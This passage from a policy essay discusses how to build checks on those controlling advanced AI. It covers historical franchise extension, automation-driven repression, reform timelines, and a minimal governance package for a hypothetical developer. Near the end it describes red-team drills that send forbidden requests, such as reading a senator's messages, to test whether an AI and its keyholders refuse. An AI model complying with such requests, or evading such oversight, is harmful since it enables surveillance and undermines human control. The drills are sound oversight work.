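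3. **Incompetent voters.** Time, pay and independent specialists help a great deal with narrow questions. They help less when the specialists share a mistake.
4. **The choice of electorate.** A country has a census and courts to settle disputes about it. The world has neither, and the most dangerous decisions affect everybody.
5. **Capture.** Lotteries and disclosure make it more expensive and easier to notice, but companies can try again every year, and public attention fades.
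6. **Future people.** Rules can keep their choices open. No voting system can settle how much the living should give up for them.
7. **Persuasion.** Today's safeguards fit text chats whose effects mostly fade within months. They may not fit an AI that people have trusted for years.
8. **Backfire.** Drafting can close some gaps, but the outcome depends on what powerful people do when they see the reform coming, and they may have better AI than the people drafting it.

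## What would have to be in place, and how soon?

Reformers can't choose how powerful people will react, but they can make sure that a reform has no essential part missing on the day it takes effect. Past checks have failed for quite different reasons, which suggest six requirements:

1. Legal authority. A law, charter or contract has to give people outside the leadership the right to decide. The French citizens who wrote climate proposals had only President Macron's promise, so they could complain but not sue.
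2. Independent information. Those people have to hear about a plan from somebody the leader doesn't control. Worker and public directors held a majority on Volkswagen's supervisory board and still didn't uncover the cheating.
3. Means of enforcement. A refusal has to stop the act or cost the leader his job. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and he was back within days.
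4. Speed. The refusal has to arrive before the damage does. A court that needs 55 days is too slow for a government that can search a million people's records in that time.
5. Protection from removal. The leader mustn't be able to dismiss the people who can refuse, or cut off their money, as Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in 2025.
6. A reason to consent. The people who hold the power now have to agree to give some of it up, or be unable to stop others from taking it.

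If each of the six requirements independently had a 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. A designer therefore gains more by working on the requirement least likely to hold than by improving one that is already likely to.

| Institution | Power that has to move | Legal instrument | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | The sole right to remove safeguards, transfer a model, or change whose orders it obeys | A charter amendment and a golden share, or a licensing law | The directors and whoever controls the votes, such as Anthropic's founders; or a legislature |
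| Executive | The power to run surveillance, policing and military AI on one person's order | A statute that funds such AI only if it needs outside approval to run | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber without him |
| Legislature or court | This institution gains power: access to the executive's logs, capable AI of its own, and the right to suspend a programme within a day | A statute, a budget and new court rules | The legislature's majority, often from the president's own party; the president, unless two thirds override him; and the judges |
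| International body | National control over how fast AI may improve itself, and over who may inspect data centres | A treaty | At least the United States and China, including two thirds of the US Senate |

Nearly every entry in the last column includes somebody who would lose power by agreeing.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Rulers have given up power before. In nineteenth-century Britain, a parliament that represented a small elite gave the vote to more and more men, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite did this because it feared revolution and people would not have believed any other offer.

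In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority, who are organised enough to revolt in some years but not in others. When a revolt threatens, the rich can pay the poor or give them the vote. Paying costs less, but everyone knows that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote lets the poor set taxes even in years when they can't revolt.

Suppose that the elite can pay each poor person at most $1,000 a year, that a revolt would be worth $5,500 to each of them, and that people value a payment 10% less for every year they must wait. The vote would bring each poor person $1,000 every year, which is worth $10,000 today. Without the vote, the elite would pay them $1,000 now and pay them again only in years when they could revolt. If they could revolt in one year out of five, the elite's offer is worth $2,800, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. If they could revolt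 in four years out of five, the offer is worth $8,200, so they will accept it without the vote.

A permanently strong workers' movement can therefore make workers less likely to win the vote, because it makes the promise of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. Germany became fully democratic in 1919, after its army had collapsed.

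Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's first reform bill in 1831, said openly that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But the elite's values may also have changed, parties may have wanted new supporters, and the middle class may have pushed for reform to gain influence. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women, but argue that fear of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote.

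The detailed evidence supports a milder version of their theory. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Peaceful agitation and mass support were important, and some members backed reform because their counties would gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but rural violence had none. Because the margin was a single vote, some influence could have been decisive. An earlier working paper by Aidt and Franck, *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, found that political violence also affected the next general election. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats led to pre-emptive reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. Aidt and Franck worked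 on all three studies, so the findings are less independent than those of three separate teams would be.

### When people lose the power to revolt

If AI could do the work of labourers and soldiers, a strike would not hurt the elite and a revolt would be hopeless. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite would then neither pay people nor share power with them. A promise of future money is worth least to people who can apply pressure today but expect to lose that ability, so they should ask for control rights now. A company that offers them an AI dividend in 2035 is making the kind of promise that the British poor had reason to distrust.

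Even control rights may not last. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, which is a poor assumption if the voters become powerless. Carvalho gives the example of Japan's samurai, whose skill with swords was no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. Japan introduced conscription in 1873, replaced the samurai's hereditary stipends with bonds of much lower value in 1876, and used its conscripts to defeat a samurai revolt the next year.

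*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) examines whether owners of capital would pay workers off or repress them. Automation widens the gap between owners and workers, so preventing a revolt with public spending becomes steadily more expensive. Repression costs a fixed share of output because it needs security forces whatever the level of inequality. Automation therefore favours repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

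They also consider a country that starts as a democracy. Once there is enough capital, its owners prefer a coup if the highest tax rate voters can impose is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R),

where R is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that the new regime falls anyway. If repression costs 20% of output and fails 5% of the time, the threshold is 24%, which many democracies' taxes exceed. If AI surveillance cuts the cost to 5%, the threshold falls to about 10%. But if repression costs half of output and fails one time in five, owners will tolerate taxes of up to 60%.

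This theory has not been tested empirically, and it treats the owners of capital as a single group that can organise a coup. Real owners compete with one another, and many of them need independent courts. Still, the formula suggests that a generous dividend is dangerous if people have no means of defending it, because higher taxes make a coup more tempting. Military AI that refuses unlawful orders would raise both R and χ. The checks should therefore be in place before the dividend, or at least be introduced with it.

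### What else could make leaders agree

Powerful people may share power because they aren't sure of winning. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that superintelligence would create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80% of it would be better than an 80% chance of all of it. Both are worth the same on average, so the argument assumes that extra wealth matters less the more you have. If the value of a share rises with its square root, an executive with an 80% chance of winning everything would accept a guaranteed 64% instead. Once his chance reached 99%, he would want at least 98%.

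So he will concede most while the race is still open, which is a reason to bargain early even if labour keeps its value. However, he would be bargaining with rivals who might beat him, and the public would benefit only if one of them represented it. Someone who wants to rule may also care much more about the last 36% than someone who wants to be rich.

Some governments have leverage that doesn't depend on workers. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the chip supply chain that would be slow to replace. They could demand a share of control over AI in return for chips and chipmaking machines, at least until the leading country could make its own.

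Public anger is a weaker threat than revolution, but it makes companies lose customers and politicians lose votes. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, and that in one survey they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits. He doesn't give the wording or the sample. An older Pew Research Center survey is easier to interpret. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and 58% said not far enough, while 21% said too far.

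People who want stricter regulation may still want officials or scientists to write it, so this is only weak evidence that they would support a citizens' veto. A better question would be whether a panel independent of both the company and the government should be able to block the sale of a dangerous model, even if that delayed useful products.

Rose also says that Taiwan's experiments with public participation, together with changes in the government's values and communication, raised trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. A politician might well share some power to gain that much trust. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid unusually well, so the experiments probably explain only part of the rise.

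Leaders may also accept a temporary loss of power when they would refuse a permanent one. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless reauthorised. It says Intelsat, the satellite organisation, attracted other countries more easily because its first agreements were temporary. Larkspur's chief executive might accept an outside veto on his hacking model for five years. But if the veto expired, he could wait until nobody was strong enough to make him renew it. His permission to use the model should expire instead, so that he has to seek a new agreement.

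### Avert, diffuse, democratise

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine claim that institutional reform alone won't be stable, because governments and companies will lose their reasons to care about people while the reform is still under way. Drago and Laine therefore want to combine reform with two other efforts.

The first task is to prevent catastrophes, so that a frightened public doesn't hand control of all AI to one authority. Proposed measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, and using AI to rewrite insecure old software. Governments would fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines.

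Drago and Laine would also spread AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. A small manufacturer might adapt a cheap model using its own knowledge and run it on its own computers, without handing that knowledge to an AI company. The longer people remain useful, the longer institutions have a reason to invest in them. They would also forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards.

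The proposal for democratising institutions combines legal reforms with new tools. An AI auditor might check a government's secret records without revealing them, and another system could track which companies had lobbied for a bill.

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample to their claim that reform alone is unstable. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But those democracies still depend on workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners would be in a weaker position if the government didn't need their children either.

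Diffusion doesn't solve this problem permanently either. Drago and Laine accept that people won't stay competitive with AI forever, and expect them eventually to live by owning and directing it. But ownership is a legal right, and a government that can ignore a court can confiscate shares and computers, so widely spread wealth ultimately depends on the same institutions as the vote. Their claim is right about reforms that rely on the goodwill of officials, but less convincing about reforms that are enforced technically, such as building weapons that won't run without a judge's key. Diffusion would mainly allow more time to build such enforcement and leave more people with something to bargain with.

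### How long reforms take

Reforms vary widely in how long they take. The last column shows when a similar reform would finish if it began in January 2027 and took as long.

| Reform | Began | Finished | Time taken | If begun in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | December 2024, with a published plan | October 2025 | 10 months | November 2027 |
| British Columbia's citizens' assembly | January 2004 | December 2004, with its report | 11 months | December 2027 |
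| Britain's first Reform Act | March 1831 | June 1832 | 15 months | April 2028 |
| EU powers over general-purpose AI models | April 2021, with the proposed AI Act | August 2026 | 64 months | May 2032 |
| Intelsat's permanent agreement | 1964, with the interim agreement | 1973 | About 9 years | About 2036 |

The EU took 40 months to bring its AI Act into force and another 24 to phase in these powers. The European Commission published the first draft, which barely dealt with general-purpose models, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI restructured much faster because its leaders wanted to and investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on it. A restructuring that took power away from those leaders would probably be slower.

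Forecasts of automated AI research vary even more. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both men work for companies that benefit from such expectations, though they also see unreleased models.

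The slow view comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI research could be automated much earlier. The institute has said that recent results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

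Drago and Laine started out between these views. In 2025 they calculated from METR's measurements that AI was almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. On METR's trend at the time, the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months. At that rate, AI would reach month-long tasks in a little over four years, in 2029 instead of 2032.

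If OpenAI meets its target, a reform that begins in January 2027 has 14 months. In that time, a company could change its charter, an assembly could report, or a legislature could pass a short statute. A law on the scale of the EU AI Act or a negotiated treaty would come too late, although rival governments might manage an interim agreement. An assembly followed by a restructuring would also be too late, because it would take 21 months and finish in October 2028. The company would do better to adopt a short list of forbidden acts at once and let the assembly revise it later.

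A government that had until 2029 could also set up a regulator and train its inspectors. If governments had until 2050, they would have time to amend constitutions and agree on a treaty with permanent institutions. The danger of the longer timeline is that nobody feels a deadline. Workers could lose a little leverage every year for two decades, and by the time reformers had an excellent design, the people who would have fought for it might no longer have the means to do so.

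Automated research is only one of the deadlines. Checks inside AI companies are more urgent than checks on robot armies, because armies will probably need people for longer than AI companies will. But the rules for military AI still have to be in place before the first large purchases.

### The smallest package

Suppose Larkspur and its home government, the United States, want to do only what is necessary. The independent nine-person body proposed earlier to hold Larkspur's golden share would have the right to block any act on a list of dangerous ones.

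| Requirement | At Larkspur | In government | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The charter lists the acts that need outside consent, including any change to the list | A statute lists the orders AI agents must refuse and the uses that need a judge | Lawyers keep finding that new projects aren't on the list |
| Independent information | Resident inspectors read the logs and may publish what they find | A register of chips and models, with unannounced inspections | The overseers learn about an incident from a newspaper |
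| Enforcement | The model won't perform a listed act without the outside body's key | Surveillance and weapons systems need similar keys | An unregistered copy of a model turns up |
| Speed | Duty officers may act alone for a day in an attack; other requests get an answer within three days | A judge is on call, and authority lapses after 14 days unless the legislature renews it | A growing share of uses count as emergencies |
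| Protection from removal | Members serve one six-year term, with five years' funding paid in advance | AI agents lose access to records if the inspector's post is vacant | A seat stays empty for two months |
| Reason to consent | The government buys only from developers with such a charter, so Larkspur's competitor Quillon faces the same condition | The statute is part of a bill that the president needs | Either leader asks for an exemption for himself |

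The annual defence authorisation act could be that bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, usually in December, and presidents rarely veto it. The December 2027 act would come three months before OpenAI's target date. Legislators might agree more readily if the statute took effect after the next presidential election, because they couldn't be sure when they voted whom it would restrain. But the next president takes office in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date, and the harm from waiting that long could outweigh the benefit of easier agreement.

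The package leaves out public shareholdings, national assemblies and a treaty. They may be valuable, but they aren't needed to stop Larkspur's chief executive from spying on a politician. The package also does little for people abroad or for workers who lose their jobs, and it wouldn't stop Larkspur and Quillon from racing.

Some failures would be hard to see. If the nine members never refuse a request, they may have been captured, or the chief executive may have stopped asking for things they would refuse. Inspectors could find out more by running unannounced drills, in which they would submit forbidden requests, such as an order to read an invented senator's messages, and publish how many got through. If 5% of such orders would succeed, 12 drills would have about a 46% chance of exposing the weakness, and 60 drills about a 95% chance. The drills would have to look real to the AI and to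 the people holding the keys. A refusal by Larkspur or the president to allow the drills would also be a sign of failure.
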